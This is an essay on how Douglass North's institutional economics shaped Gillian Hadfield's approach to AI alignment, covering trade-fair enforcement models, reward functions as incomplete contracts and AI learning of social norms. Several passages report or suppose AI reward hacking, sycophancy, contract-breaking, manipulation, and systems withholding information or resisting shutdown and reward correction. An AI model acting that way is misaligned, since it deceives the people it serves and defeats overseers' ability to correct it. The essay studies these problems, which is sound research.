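# Douglass North's institutional economics in Gillian Hadfield's approach to AI alignment

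## From Douglass North to Gillian Hadfield: institutions as the rules of the game, 1990 to 2017

Institutional economics is the study of how rules, and the ways people enforce them, affect what an economy can do. One of its central figures was Douglass North (1920–2015), an American economic historian who shared the 1993 Nobel prize in economics. Gillian Hadfield, an economist and legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, works in the same tradition and has applied it to AI alignment, the match between what an AI system pursues and what the people concerned value. She starts from the idea that human societies had an alignment problem long before computers existed. People with different aims have to live and trade together, and when they manage it, they do so through norms, courts and other institutions. She argues that AI systems that act among people must be able to interpret those institutions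 and be accountable to them. The theory behind this argument took shape between 1990 and 2017. It has little to do with machines, and much of it concerns merchants who might cheat each other.

### North's account

North (1990) defines institutions as "the rules of the game in a society", or more formally as "humanly devised constraints that shape human interaction", in *An introduction to institutions and institutional change*, the opening chapter of his book *Institutions, Institutional Change and Economic Performance*. *Transaction Costs, Institutions, and Economic Performance* (1992), an essay drawn from the book, breaks the definition into formal rules such as statutes, informal constraints such as conventions and norms of behaviour, and the enforcement of both. People may hold themselves to a rule, the injured party may retaliate, or a third party such as a court or the neighbours may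 step in. A rule that nobody enforces is hardly an institution in this sense. A sanction is any penalty for breaking a rule, including mockery and exclusion as well as court-awarded damages.

North calls firms, political parties, regulators and universities "organizations" rather than institutions. They are the players of the game, and their members acquire whatever skills the rules reward. He writes that organizations will invest in becoming better pirates where piracy brings the highest return.

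Rules affect output through transaction costs, which are the costs of finding a partner, agreeing terms, checking performance and enforcing the deal. In the textbook market these are zero. North's example in the 1990 book is the sale of an American house. The buyer can easily measure the plot, but not the upkeep or the neighbours. The seller knows the condition of the house, and the buyer knows whether the money is available. So they pay for lawyers, agents, title insurance and credit checks, and any remaining uncertainty lowers the value of the house. North (1991), in *Institutions*, puts the part of these costs that passes through markets at 25 percent of US gross national product in 1870 and 45 percent in 1970. Since measuring everything is too expensive, most contracts are incomplete, and reputation and custom fill the gaps. Drawing on contract theory, Hadfield later applied the idea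 of incomplete contracts to the reward functions that score an AI system's actions in training.

North thinks people mostly keep rules that make everyone poorer, and he calls economic history "overwhelmingly a story of economies that failed" to find rules that sustain growth. One reason is that people with bargaining power write rules that favour themselves. The other is path dependence. Organizations grow up around the existing rules, and people learn the skills that pay under them and make new contracts on the assumption that the old framework will last.

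North's best illustration is the suq, the bazaar of North Africa and the Middle East, where a trader gets ahead by knowing more than the other party and haggling harder. No one publishes prices and no effective court enforces contracts, so a voluntary association to fix the problem would not be profitable for its founders. Merchants at medieval European fairs also gained from haggling well, but they could gain too by setting up a merchant court or finding a way to discount bills of exchange, and those investments slowly changed the rules. North extends this reasoning to the Americas, where newly independent Latin American states adopted constitutions on the US model and then drifted back to centralized bureaucratic rule. The comparison is a sketch, and much else differed between the two regions, but it shows why he refuses to equate institutions with written law.

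### The judge at the trade fair

North claims that strangers cooperate only when some institution gives them reason to. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) turn this claim into a model that can be checked by hand. The model is set at the Champagne fairs, the hub of European commerce in the twelfth and thirteenth centuries, where a merchant could sell bad cloth and leave before the buyer unrolled it.

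In each deal, both traders get 1 if they are both honest and 0 if they both cheat. A trader who cheats an honest partner gets α, which is more than 1, and the partner loses β. Let α be 2 and β be 1. The discount factor δ is the weight a trader puts on the next deal relative to the present one, and it is close to 1 when trade is frequent.

If two merchants deal only with each other and a cheat never trades again, honesty is worth 1 + δ + δ² + … = 1/(1 − δ), where δ is the value of the next trade relative to the current one. Cheating is worth 2, once, so honesty is at least as good as cheating if δ is at least 0.5.

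Merchants can sustain honest trade even if no two of them meet twice, as long as everyone knows what everyone else did last time. The next merchant can then punish a cheat on the victim's behalf, and others can punish anyone who fails to do so. Milgrom and colleagues prove that this works whenever δ is at least the larger of β/(1 + β) and (α − 1)/(1 + β), which is again 0.5 with these numbers.

Suppose each trader instead meets an endless series of strangers, never the same one twice, and learns nothing about their past. Cheating then doesn't affect how future partners treat the cheater, so everyone cheats at every opportunity, however patient they are.

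A judge who keeps records repairs this, even without police. The sequence of play is:

1. Before a deal, each trader may pay Q to ask the judge whether the partner has an unpaid judgment on record.
2. The two trade, honestly or not.
3. A trader who made the query may file a complaint, at a personal cost C.
4. The judge, who in this version never errs, awards damages J to an honest victim of a cheat.
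5. The cheat pays or refuses. Nobody can force payment, but the judge enters unpaid judgments in a permanent record, and other traders refuse honest dealings with anyone who has one.

A cheat who pays up may therefore trade again. Write f(J) for what it costs the cheat to pay damages of J, which is more than J if, say, land has to go at a bad price. Honest trade holds together exactly when

(1 − Q)δ/(1 − δ) ≥ f(J) ≥ max[α − 1, f(C)].

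The left-hand side is the value of staying in good standing, and a cheat will refuse to pay damages that exceed it. The right-hand side is the minimum for damages, which must cancel the gain from cheating, α − 1, and cover the victim's cost of complaining. With α at 2 and a query price of 0.1, the condition becomes 0.9δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, or δ of at least about 0.53, provided that complaining costs little. The threshold would be the same if the judge barred every cheat for life. With records, strangers therefore need a δ only slightly above the 0.5 that lasting partners need, though each trader nets 0.9 per deal instead of 1.

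The condition on complaints matters because by the time a victim knows about the fraud, the money is gone, and a complaint mostly benefits the cheat's future partners. If damages don't cover the cost of complaining, no one files, the record stays blank, and traders learn nothing from a query. Suppose a complaint costs 3, three times the profit on a deal, and paying damages wastes nothing. The damages must then be at least 3, and the cheat will pay them only if δ is about 0.77 or more. The rule that only those who made a query may complain gives each trader a private reason to check the record, and these checks deter cheating.

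The system can work even under fairly bad conditions. In one case that Milgrom and colleagues tabulate, traders stay honest at a discount factor of 0.9 even though cheating pays seven times as much as honest trade, a query costs a third of the profit, a complaint costs three times the profit, and half of any assets handed over in settlement are lost.

This system assumes an honest judge. The three economists also consider a judge who threatens to damage a trader's clean record unless the trader pays a bribe. Under some conditions traders refuse, because anyone who pays once expects to pay forever, and the judge loses only the query fee. They concede that a cheat who bribes the judge to hide an unpaid judgment is harder to stop. North finds a similar problem with the state. A state can seize property, which spares traders the cost of checking each other's records, but its rulers can also seize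 property for themselves. "If we cannot do without the state, we cannot do with it either," he writes in the 1990 book, and he admits that nobody knows how to build an impartial enforcer on purpose.

### Ogilvie's objection

The history behind the model is shaky. In *What Lessons for Economic Development Can We Draw from the Champagne Fairs?* (2012), Edwards and the economic historian Sheilagh Ogilvie find that public authorities, not private judges, enforced contracts at the fairs. Ogilvie wrote in a column that Naked Capitalism reposted in 2015 that each fair had a dedicated public court. Nicholas Almendares, in a 2025 review of the trade-fair paper for the blog Truth on the Market, also notes some doubt about whether the "law merchant", the merchants' own body of law, ever existed as a legal code.

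This makes the fairs look like poor evidence that trade can flourish without public courts. It does less damage to the mathematical model, because the judge in it could be anyone, and Milgrom and colleagues allow for local officials and for judges appointed by the local lord. But they also report that the fairs imprisoned cheats, so exclusion from future trade was not the only deterrent to cheating.

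Ogilvie's deeper objection concerns why institutions exist at all. In *Medieval Champagne Fairs* she argues that the fairs flourished while rulers offered their services to everyone, and that trade declined and moved elsewhere once rulers reserved those services for privileged groups. An institution may last because it serves the people who control it, and then its survival is not evidence that it is efficient. This undermines the claim in North's co-authored trade-fair paper that the law merchant appears to have kept transaction costs to a minimum. It is much less of a problem for North's book, which is closer to Ogilvie's view than to the paper's on this point. In the book he calls institutions everywhere "a mixed bag" and attributes the costly ones to bargaining power.

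### Rules or equilibria

Economists also disagree about what kind of thing an institution is. Greif and Kingston (2011) separate the question of how a society comes to have its institutions from the question of why people go along with them. Calling institutions "the rules of the game", as North does, explains neither by itself. According to Shepsle (2016) in *The Rules of the Game*, North takes the rules as given and works out how people will play, while a rival school treats the rules themselves as part of a larger equilibrium, a pattern of behaviour in which no one gains by changing their own behaviour alone.

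Suppose a road has a posted limit of 50, but everyone drives at 60 and the police stop only people driving above 70. On the rules view, the institution is the posted limit and its patchy enforcement. On the equilibrium view, it is what drivers and police actually do and expect of one another. The equilibrium view is better suited to informal norms, which often have no outside enforcer. Wallis (2019) explains that a pattern can enforce itself if enough people expect it and respond to it. But the equilibrium view has no obvious place for rules as things people state, argue over and deliberately change. Hindriks and Guala conclude in *Institutions, Rules, and Equilibria* that each account fails alone and that the two work together.

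That seems right, and the trade-fair model is already a mixture, since the procedure for queries and complaints comes from outside the game while obedience to it is an equilibrium. Anyone who wants a machine to respect institutions can put written rules in a document, but has to find out which acts people really punish in order to learn an equilibrium.

### Law as coordinated punishment

Hadfield has worked closely with both of North's co-authors on the trade-fair paper. Paul Milgrom sat on the committee for her 1990 Stanford doctorate in economics, according to her curriculum vitae, and Barry Weingast has been her regular co-author since 2012. In 2014 she and Weingast contributed a chapter, "Constitutions as Coordinating Devices", to a volume subtitled *The Legacy of Douglass North*. Hadfield, Leibo and colleagues explicitly link North's work to AI in *Cross Disciplinary Insights Into Alignment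 in Humans and Machines* (2024), a tutorial at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. In her part, Hadfield asks what institutions are and answers with a slide that carries North's name and the words "Institutions are the rules of the game in a society". The tutorial's reading list, *Resources* (2024), includes North's 1991 article, a second North article from 1992 (misfiled under "Douglass"), and Shepsle's critique.

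Hadfield takes the definition and the question from North, but she and Weingast developed the mechanism themselves in articles from 2012 and 2014, drawing also on legal philosophy. In the model of the fair, the judge never errs and everyone agrees on what counts as cheating. Hadfield and Weingast drop the assumption that everyone agrees. Suppose a seller delivers late and blames the weather. One buyer considers this a breach, while another considers it bad luck. A boycott hurts the seller only if both buyers join, and joining means giving up a profitable trade, so neither will join without some confidence that the other will too.

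The buyers lack a shared verdict on whether an act counts as wrong. A classification institution is a recognised source, such as a court or a council of elders, that supplies this verdict. It need not punish anyone. Once it has ruled, each buyer can expect the others to act on the ruling, so the boycott becomes worth joining. Hadfield and colleagues call the resulting equilibrium a normative social order, in which community members themselves punish what the community has classed as punishable. The sanctions range from mockery and ostracism to fines and prison.

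This gives Hadfield and Weingast an unusual explanation of law's features. The legal philosopher Lon Fuller argued in 1964 that law has an "inner morality" that requires rules to be general, public, clear, stable and free of contradiction. Hadfield and Weingast derive a similar list from the incentives of people who have to punish together. If two courts give opposite verdicts, some people will punish and others won't. General rules let people predict how a new case will go. An open process lets each person know that the others have heard the ruling too. A buyer who expects the court always to side with someone else has little reason to bear the cost of a boycott.

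This is a persuasive account of how legal order can hold up without a state. But it is not evidence that any particular legal system arose this way, and it puts only loose limits on what a group will punish. Hadfield's slides cite Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson's 1992 paper "Punishment Allows the Evolution of Cooperation (or Anything Else) in Sizable Groups". A group can coordinate on a cruel rule as firmly as on a useful one. Ogilvie's objection applies here too, because whoever controls the classification institution can steer everyone else's sanctions.

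### *Rules for a Flat World*

In her 2017 book *Rules for a Flat World*, Hadfield turns from how law works to whether it still works well enough. She uses the term "legal infrastructure" for the actors, markets, norms and institutions that produce and apply legal rules. She argues that today's legal infrastructure developed to serve the industrial economies of the twentieth century, in which large firms operated mostly within national borders. Supply chains now cross dozens of jurisdictions and digital products change in months, but legislatures, courts and a protected legal profession still produce rules slowly and at great expense. Many ordinary people cannot afford legal help, and in poor countries much of the population has no access to a working legal system.

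The diagnosis resembles North's path dependence, with lawyers in the role of the organizations that grew up around the old rules. Hadfield had already studied the legal profession for years, and her 2008 article examined what its control over corporate legal markets costs the economy. Her remedy is to let private providers compete to design and supply rules under government oversight, an idea she later developed into regulatory markets for AI.

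The book is in some tension with the earlier model, because Hadfield and Weingast list stability among the features that make a classification institution work, and people will not coordinate on rules that change every few months. H. L. A. Hart, another legal philosopher Hadfield uses, draws a distinction that offers a partial solution. Primary rules tell people how to behave, while secondary rules settle how primary rules are made, changed and enforced. The secondary rules could stay stable while the primary rules change faster. Ogilvie's question about the rulers of Champagne also applies to competing private suppliers, who might keep the secondary rules stable or might change them to favour their best customers.

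## 2018 and 2019: AI reward functions as incomplete contracts

Designers train many AI systems with a reward function, a rule that scores the system's actions and so defines what it learns to pursue. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, and Gillian Hadfield compare this rule to a contract between a principal, who delegates a task, and an agent, who carries it out. In 2019 they published a condensed version of the preprint under the same title for a conference on AI, ethics and society.

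Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield open with a system that OpenAI trained on a boat-racing video game. OpenAI rewarded the system with the game's points, and it learned to circle around the targets that earned points without ever finishing the race. Contracts go wrong in similar ways. A farmer might agree to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 without settling what happens if a hurricane destroys the crop or the peas arrive rotten. A complete contract would align the two parties perfectly by fixing the agent's reward for every action in every possible circumstance, but people can almost never write one. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that faulty reward functions are just as "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

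### Why both have gaps

They match the reasons in a table, which in plainer words runs as follows:

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties can't think of every circumstance | The designers can't either, so the system has side effects nobody foresaw |
| Thinking and drafting are costly | Engineering a fuller reward is costly |
| Nobody can describe some facts clearly or prove them to a court | No known technique can teach the system some rewards |
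| The parties plan to renegotiate when they know more | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties expect a third party, such as a judge, to fill gaps in a dispute | A third party fills gaps in the reward |
| One party gains from a gap | Designers hide information from the system on purpose, or the system acts to preserve its current reward |

Limited foresight, cost and technical limits leave reward functions incomplete much as they do contracts. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that strategic behavior is harder to carry over to AI, because designers don't negotiate a reward function with the machine. Still, a system that expects its designers to rewrite its reward might withhold information to prevent the change. The parallel with third parties is the least developed. Courts routinely fill gaps in contracts, but Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield leave "for another day" whether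 robots will need legal institutions of their own.

### What contract theory offers

Contract theorists assume that agents are strategic and will pursue their own payoff at the principal's expense. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call an AI system *weakly strategic* if its stated reward differs from what people value, because it will then do whatever scores well even when that leaves people worse off. The boat-racing system is weakly strategic in this sense. A *strongly strategic* system could also rewrite its reward function, alter its hardware or manipulate people. In 2018, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield did not know whether strongly strategic systems would ever exist.

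For weakly strategic systems they borrow two results, one of which concerns property rights. If a contract can't cover everything, someone must have the authority to decide what happens in the gaps. The economists Sanford Grossman, Oliver Hart and John Moore showed that ownership should go to the party whose uncontracted decisions matter more for joint profit. Sometimes the best solution is to sell the firm to the agent, who then keeps whatever the work earns.

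This suggests rewarding an AI system for the wider results of its task. A system that tags photographs on a social network could also gain or lose points for the network's size, its advertising revenue and bad publicity. Google's tagging software once labelled Black people as gorillas, which probably hurt the company on all these measures. But advertising revenue is only another proxy for what people value. To fully "sell the firm" to a machine, designers would have to give it the true human utility function, and they don't know how to write that down.

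The other, more useful result comes from Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, North's co-author on the trade fairs. They studied jobs in which the employer can measure only some of the work. A school that pays teachers by test scores will get more test practice and less creative problem-solving, so a fixed salary may be better. Likewise, designers of a self-driving car who can reliably reward speed but not courtesy to other drivers may do better to weaken the reward for speed.

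Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, turn this into a model of AI training. A system divides limited effort among several qualities of its output, but evaluators score only some of them. For example, a system might have 10 units of effort to divide between two equally valuable qualities, each worth the square root of the effort spent on it. The best split is 5 and 5. If evaluators score only one quality, and the system's behaviour depends half on that score and half on what people really want, the scored quality has a weight of 1 and the unscored one 0.5. The system then splits its effort 8 to 2 in favour of the scored quality.

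Wang and Huang prove that unscored qualities never get more than their ideal share of effort. They use the model to explain sycophancy: human raters struggle to tell a correct but unwelcome answer from a pleasing wrong one, so training puts too much weight on pleasing. The example above contradicts their further claim that a scored quality gets too little effort whenever its reward is below its true value. If the reward for the scored quality falls from 1 to 0.9, that quality still gets about 7.8 units instead of the ideal 5, because the unscored quality has even less weight.

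They expect the problem to grow as systems get more tools, because tools interact. If every tool and every pair of tools needs its own check, 10 tools require 55 checks and 100 tools require 5,050. Evaluators who can run five checks per tool would cover 91 percent of the checks with 10 tools, but only about 10 percent with 100. The loss need not be large, since many unchecked interactions may hardly matter.

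The results that Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield borrow for strongly strategic systems are more speculative. Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the capacity to get one's choice carried out. Employees have less reason to investigate if their boss has the right and the knowledge to overrule them, so a boss may gain by staying uninformed. An AI system might similarly have reasons to withhold the information its overseers need to switch it off at the right time. Designers would have to trade informed oversight against performance.

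Michael Spence's work on signalling suggests a test of alignment. Suppose a degree raises pay by 1 and costs able applicants 0.5 but weaker ones 1.5. Only able applicants will get the degree, so employers can use it to identify them even if the course taught nothing. Similarly, a badly aligned system loses more from human intervention than a well aligned one, so a system's willingness to ask for human input might reveal how well aligned it is. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield point out that a system could cheat by asking often about harmless choices and never about the ones that matter.

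Hart showed that the original contract sets the terms on which the parties can later renegotiate. Similarly, a system that expects a high score under its first reward function may need some compensation before it accepts a corrected one, and designers should consider this in advance. They might avoid the need for compensation by making the system uncertain about its own reward, so that human corrections are useful information.

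These suggestions are not backed by experiments or algorithms. *Reward Shaping for (Inference-Time) Alignment* (2026) credits the two with treating the reward as a contract but describes their work as mostly a conceptual framework. The 2026 paper itself offers a principal-agent model for language models that can be implemented.

### The box-carrier and the vase

The preprint's central claim, that law and culture complete human contracts, comes from legal scholarship. The main example is adapted from a 2016 paper by Dario Amodei and colleagues. A robot receives a reward for each box it carries across a room. There were no obstacles during training, but now a vase stands in its path. The robot knocks the vase over because its reward function includes no penalty for breaking it.

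A person hired on the same terms, with pay per box and no clause about vases, would walk around the vase. Human contracts include implied terms, which are unwritten obligations that law or custom adds to an agreement. A worker who breaks the vase may have to pay for it, lose the job, get a bad reputation or feel ashamed. Implied terms also protect the worker, who has no duty to finish the job if the employer locks the door. Because both sides know this in advance, they can sensibly sign a contract with many gaps.

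Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think that loading a list of norms into the robot is as impossible as writing a complete contract, because the right action depends so much on the setting. If the robot's boxes hold equipment for trauma patients, nobody minds if it breaks the vase. But the vase might be sacred, and the patients might believe that breaking it will anger the gods and slow their recovery. In a May 2018 talk, *AI Alignment and Incomplete Contracting*, they reduce the system's task to predicting which acts the people around it would class as deserving a sanction, and giving those acts negative weight.

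In an invented example, a robot earns one point for each box it moves. It moves 10 boxes an hour if it goes straight through the vase and 9 if it goes around. It counts a sanction as a loss of 5 points. If it puts the chance of a sanction at 0.9, the expected loss is 4.5 points, more than the 1 point it gains by going straight, so it goes around. In a medical emergency, it might put the chance at 0.1. The expected loss is then 0.5 points, so it goes straight. At a chance of 0.2, the expected loss equals the gain.

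By the same arithmetic, if the detour meant 5 fewer boxes instead of 1, the robot would break the vase even at a 0.9 chance of condemnation. It weighs the penalty for violating the norm against the gain, so it will violate the norm whenever the gain is large enough. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield call for a negative weight on wrongful acts but don't work out how large it should be.

They also distinguish teaching machines a community's norms from the more familiar project of teaching them human preferences. The employer may not care about the vase if it belongs to somebody else. Norms are patterns in what a community approves and punishes, and adding up individual preferences won't reveal them.

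### What is Northian about it

The preprint's reference list does not include North. It relies largely on economists such as Oliver Williamson and Hart to explain why contracts are incomplete. Its account of how people cope with the gaps draws on the legal scholar Ian Macneil, the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who stressed the social relations around economic deals, and Hadfield's 2014 article with Barry Weingast on how communities coordinate punishment. The 2019 version drops the 2014 article from its references.

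Much of the argument would nonetheless be familiar to a reader of North, who also thought that complete contracts are too expensive and that custom helps to fill the gaps. But it lacks North's pessimism about institutions. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield assume that the parties can expect a neutral process to fill the gaps. North thought that powerful people write rules to suit themselves, and would have wanted to know who runs that process. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also want machines to read a community's norms "whatever [their] content", including unjust ones.

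### Workers and machines

LaCroix and Bengio (2020), in *Learning from Learning Machines*, present the comparison as a formal analogy and judge it strong. They list the matching features but admit that they have not listed any differences, and each relevant difference would weaken the analogy.

An important difference is that human workers have interests of their own and fear penalties, whereas an AI system's goals come from training. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield acknowledge that, in principle, the designer and the machine share a goal because the designer chose it. They reply that a conflict of interest can arise as soon as training begins with a reward that differs from what people value. They concede more on penalties, writing that fines and exclusion "seem difficult to transpose to the AI context". Instead, they propose an internalized sanction, modelled on guilt and shame, in which the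 system would lose points whenever it predicts that the community would judge its act wrongful.

This differs from fear of punishment. A worker who cares only about external penalties also considers the chance of getting caught. If that chance is 0.1, the expected loss in the vase example falls from 4.5 to 0.45, and the worker breaks the vase. A robot with an internalized sanction counts the full 4.5 even when nobody is watching. But the community no longer imposes the sanction, so the robot's good behaviour depends on whether its designers taught it to predict condemnation accurately and give that condemnation enough weight, which is again a problem of reward design.

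Kolt (2025), in *Governing AI Agents*, argues that incentives designed for people work poorly on AI agents because AI agents are "wired differently". Bonuses and fines rely on self-interest, which a machine may lack, and a designer who built it in would create the conflict that agency law tries to prevent. AI agents also often fail because they lack competence, not motivation, as when a customer-service system misstates company policy in an unfamiliar case. But Kolt accepts that AI agents, like human ones, must interpret vague instructions. US agency law expects an agent to infer reasonably what the principal wants and sometimes to ask. His objection therefore applies much more to penalties than to implied terms.

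*Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) defends the analogy by arguing that language-model agents have begun to deceive people and pursue hidden goals, such as self-preservation. Principal-agent theory addresses this combination of divergent goals and hidden information. Such behavior weakens the claim that machines have no interests, though a system that resists shutdown won't necessarily respond to a fine.

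A separate dispute concerns how much economic models can reveal about AI risk. In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson argued that fears of AI systems escaping human control do not fit the large literature on agency failures. Stuart Armstrong replied in *And the AI would have got away with it too, if* that this literature is relevant only if institutions or rivals can restrain the AI.

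Carlier and Davidson (2020), in *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI risk?*, conclude that existing models offer little evidence either way. After a long search, they found only two papers in which the principal reasons less well than the agent. A small change in a model's assumptions can change its result. Most models also assume that courts enforce contracts and that the principal knows every action open to the agent, whereas the worry about AI accidents is that a system will do something nobody thought of.

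These criticisms are serious for the borrowed results on authority and signalling, but less so for the argument about the vase, which starts from a circumstance nobody thought of. One commenter on the post answered that the "contract" with an AI is a metaphor for its motivation, so enforcement is not an issue. That is close to what Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield mean, but it applies only to the terms that the designers put into the reward, and they left the implied terms out.

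### Language models

In 2025, Hadfield returned to the analogy in *Societal Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment*, written with Stańczak, Meade and colleagues. In a common training method, people choose the better of two answers and a reward model learns scores that fit their choices. The chance that people prefer answer 1 to answer 0 is e^(r₁)/(e^(r₁) + e^(r₀)), where r₁ and r₀ are the scores, so a one-point lead means a 73 percent chance. Stańczak and colleagues treat these scores as an incomplete contract because raters compare only a small sample of possible answers. They consider "constitutional AI" a partial remedy. In this method, a model criticizes and rewrites its answers according to written principles, somewhat as a legal system applies general laws to particular cases.

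They stretch the analogy when they describe a model as implicitly accepting or rejecting its contract, because a model can't refuse the work. They do warn against taking the metaphor too literally. They argue that treating alignment as a contract that experts must finish assumes clearly defined parties and leaves designers in charge. They want the communities that a model affects to help decide what it should pursue, which partly addresses North's concern about who writes the rules.

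*Getting In Contract with Large Language Models* (2025) applies the theory to organizations that adopt a model trained by others. These organizations can screen the model before adopting it and monitor its output afterwards, and neither measure relies on the threat of punishment to influence the model.

Researchers have also had language models negotiate and perform contracts. In *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026), the models got less value from their contracts than a simple rule for making concessions did. They left out contingencies they could easily have included, and they broke contracts when it was convenient. Prompts that prohibited breach or appealed to repeated dealings reduced the cheating, though often with a substantial loss of value. The researchers conclude that reliable compliance will require real institutional incentives. Language models have presumably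 read a great deal about broken promises, so they are more likely to give the norm too little weight than to be unaware of it.

Such incentives do not have to be fines. *Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) applies much of standard contract theory to AI agents and adds that a contract's designer can control an agent's access to tools, computing power and outside systems. An operator can cut off that access even if the agent does not fear losing it.

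## 2019 to 2026: AI systems that read and follow a community's norms

To know that it should walk around the vase, a robot must know what the people in the room would condemn, which they have probably never written down. In *Legible Normativity for AI Alignment* (2018), presented at a conference in 2019, Hadfield-Menell, Andrus and Hadfield use the Awá, hunter-gatherers in Brazil, to explain why a robot would fail to learn this by watching people and copying only what serves a purpose. Awá men spend four or more hours a day making and repairing arrows. They use only dark feathers, smoke every part over a grill and keep the finished arrows warm. On nine foraging trips in one season, they carried 402 arrows and used 9, and they shot most of their game with a shotgun.

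Smoking the feathers and making so many arrows are rules in the village. A machine that inferred the purpose of arrow-making would leave out the smoked feathers and make far fewer arrows. One man makes very long arrows with bright feathers, and the others mock him. He is also the only man who doesn't socialize with the rest of the village.

### What silly rules are good for

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call a rule "silly" if its content has no direct effect on anyone's welfare, however seriously people take it. In their explanation, such rules help members of a group learn whether others will step in when someone breaks a rule that matters, such as a rule against theft. A dress code comes up every day and breaking it harms nobody, so members can learn from how others enforce it instead of waiting for a theft.

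Suppose a newcomer thinks it equally likely that 80 percent or 20 percent of a group punish violations. If the newcomer sees someone punish a violation, the probability that the figure is 80 percent rises to 0.5 × 0.8/(0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8. After four such cases in a row, it is 0.8⁴/(0.8⁴ + 0.2⁴), or about 0.996. Rules that demand little of people and are often tested can supply those four cases quickly.

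In the model of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, group members meet in random pairs, one as the potential victim and the other as a bystander. An outsider then breaks a rule unless the bystander is a punisher, a member who always penalizes violations. Under an important rule, the victim gains 1 if the bystander is a punisher and loses 1 otherwise. Under a silly rule, the victim gets 0 either way. Punishers lose a small amount in each interaction to show that they are punishers. Anyone can leave and get 0, so even without that loss, staying is worthwhile only if more than half the members are punishers. Silly rules add interactions without reducing the number of important ones. If they govern 90 percent of interactions, a member goes through ten interactions for each important one.

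The three ran simulations with 1,000 groups of 100 members for each setting. When 60 percent of a group are punishers and everyone has long known it, members learn nothing from silly rules, and punishers still pay a fee to enforce them. An important interaction is worth 0.1 on average, since a member is the victim half the time and then gains 0.2 on average. If silly rules govern 95 percent of interactions and the fee is 0.02, a punisher pays the fee 20 times per important interaction, or 0.4, and is better off leaving. In the simulation, groups with many silly rules collapsed quickly at this fee, while those with the fewest kept their members.

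Silly rules help when members become less confident in their estimate of how many bystanders will punish. Members of the settled group behave as if they had watched 50 bystanders, 30 of whom punished, so seeing one who doesn't punish only lowers their estimate from 60 to 59 percent. After a shock, they behave as if they had watched only two. Their estimate is still 60 percent, but one bystander who doesn't punish cuts it to 40 percent, and they may leave a group worth staying in. With a low fee, about three quarters of the groups with 90 percent silly rules survived 250 important interactions per member, with 50 members on average. Groups with fewer silly rules lost most of their members before settling down. When the true share of punishers fell to 40 percent, the groups with many silly rules broke up fastest, which was the right outcome because membership was no longer worthwhile.

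The argument makes the strong assumption that the same people enforce every rule, so a rebuke for breaking a rule about hats is good evidence of whether theft is punished. Real communities can strictly enforce rules about hats and ignore fraud, and a newcomer there would wrongly infer that fraud is punished too.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that an AI system should model the difference between important and silly rules. A system that gives all enforced rules equal weight will compromise on them equally when it can't follow them all, but it should give up silly rules, such as a dress code, first. They also ask, but don't answer, what happens if many machines, such as self-driving cars, join a human group and ignore its silly rules. People might then see less enforcement and lose confidence in the important rules too.

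### The berry experiment

In the 2018 model, members know the rules and punishers punish automatically. *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2022) describes agents that learned both to punish and to comply by trial and error. Each population had 12 agents, and eight at a time played episodes of 1,000 time steps in a simple two-dimensional world. Each agent was a separate neural network that initially acted at random and received only the pixels around it as input.

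Agents earned 4 points for each berry they ate. Berries of one colour were poisonous, and 100 steps after eating one, an agent earned only 1 point for each further berry. By then it had eaten many other berries, so it was hard to learn which one had poisoned it. Human groups face similar problems. An earlier preprint by Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2020), *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement*, describes Latin American communities that add ash to the pot when they cook maize. The ash helps the body absorb niacin and so prevents pellagra, which can be fatal, but the cooks generally explain it only as tradition.

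Agents could also fire a "punishing beam", which cost the user 20 points and the target 35. The researchers compared three conditions:

- With no rules, punishing never paid.
- With an important rule, an agent that ate a poisonous berry changed colour in the eyes of the others, and anyone who hit it with the beam made a net gain of 15 points.
- With an added silly rule, eating a certain harmless berry had the same consequences.

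The agents learned to avoid the poison with either set of taboos, but never without rules. Once they had learned, the group earned more in total than it did without rules, even after subtracting the rewards lost through punishment. The silly rule raised group earnings further, but only in the middle of training. Köster and colleagues divided training into ten periods and found an advantage in the fourth, fifth and sixth, but only the advantages in the fourth and fifth remained statistically significant after they corrected for making ten comparisons.

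They explain this by the order in which the agents learned. The agents first stopped hitting innocent agents, then got better at punishing offenders, and only then began to avoid the taboo berries. Chasing an offender takes the same skill whatever the offence, so a second taboo gives agents more practice at it. But an agent has to learn to avoid each forbidden berry separately. In tests of single agents in an empty room, those trained with the silly rule were quicker to punish a marked agent and avoided the poisonous berry more.

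Among the 15 populations with only the important rule, those that punished more early in training tended to spend less time poisoned later (a correlation of −0.79). Among the 15 with the silly rule, the correlation was −0.39, too weak to distinguish from chance. This second result fits the explanation less well, although these populations all punished a lot early on and differed less from one another.

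Silly rules may therefore also serve as training in enforcement. But the experiment leaves out much of what makes norms hard to learn and enforce. The environment decided which berries were taboo and marked every offender without error, much like the infallible judge in the model of the Champagne fairs. It also rewarded agents for punishing offenders, so the experiment can't explain why they would punish without that reward. The small networks started with no concept of a norm, whereas language models are trained on a great deal of text about norms before they encounter any community.

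### Appropriate for whom?

Joel Leibo, one of Köster's co-authors, later led *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024). Hadfield is not an author, but the acknowledgements thank her "above all" and call her contribution "absolutely critical" to most of its ideas. People act differently with friends than at the office, and a system that helps to write comedy should behave differently from one that handles customer complaints. In this theory, people mostly decide how to act by asking what someone like them does in a situation like this, rather than by calculating which action best serves their values. Other people's approval and disapproval shape the answer.

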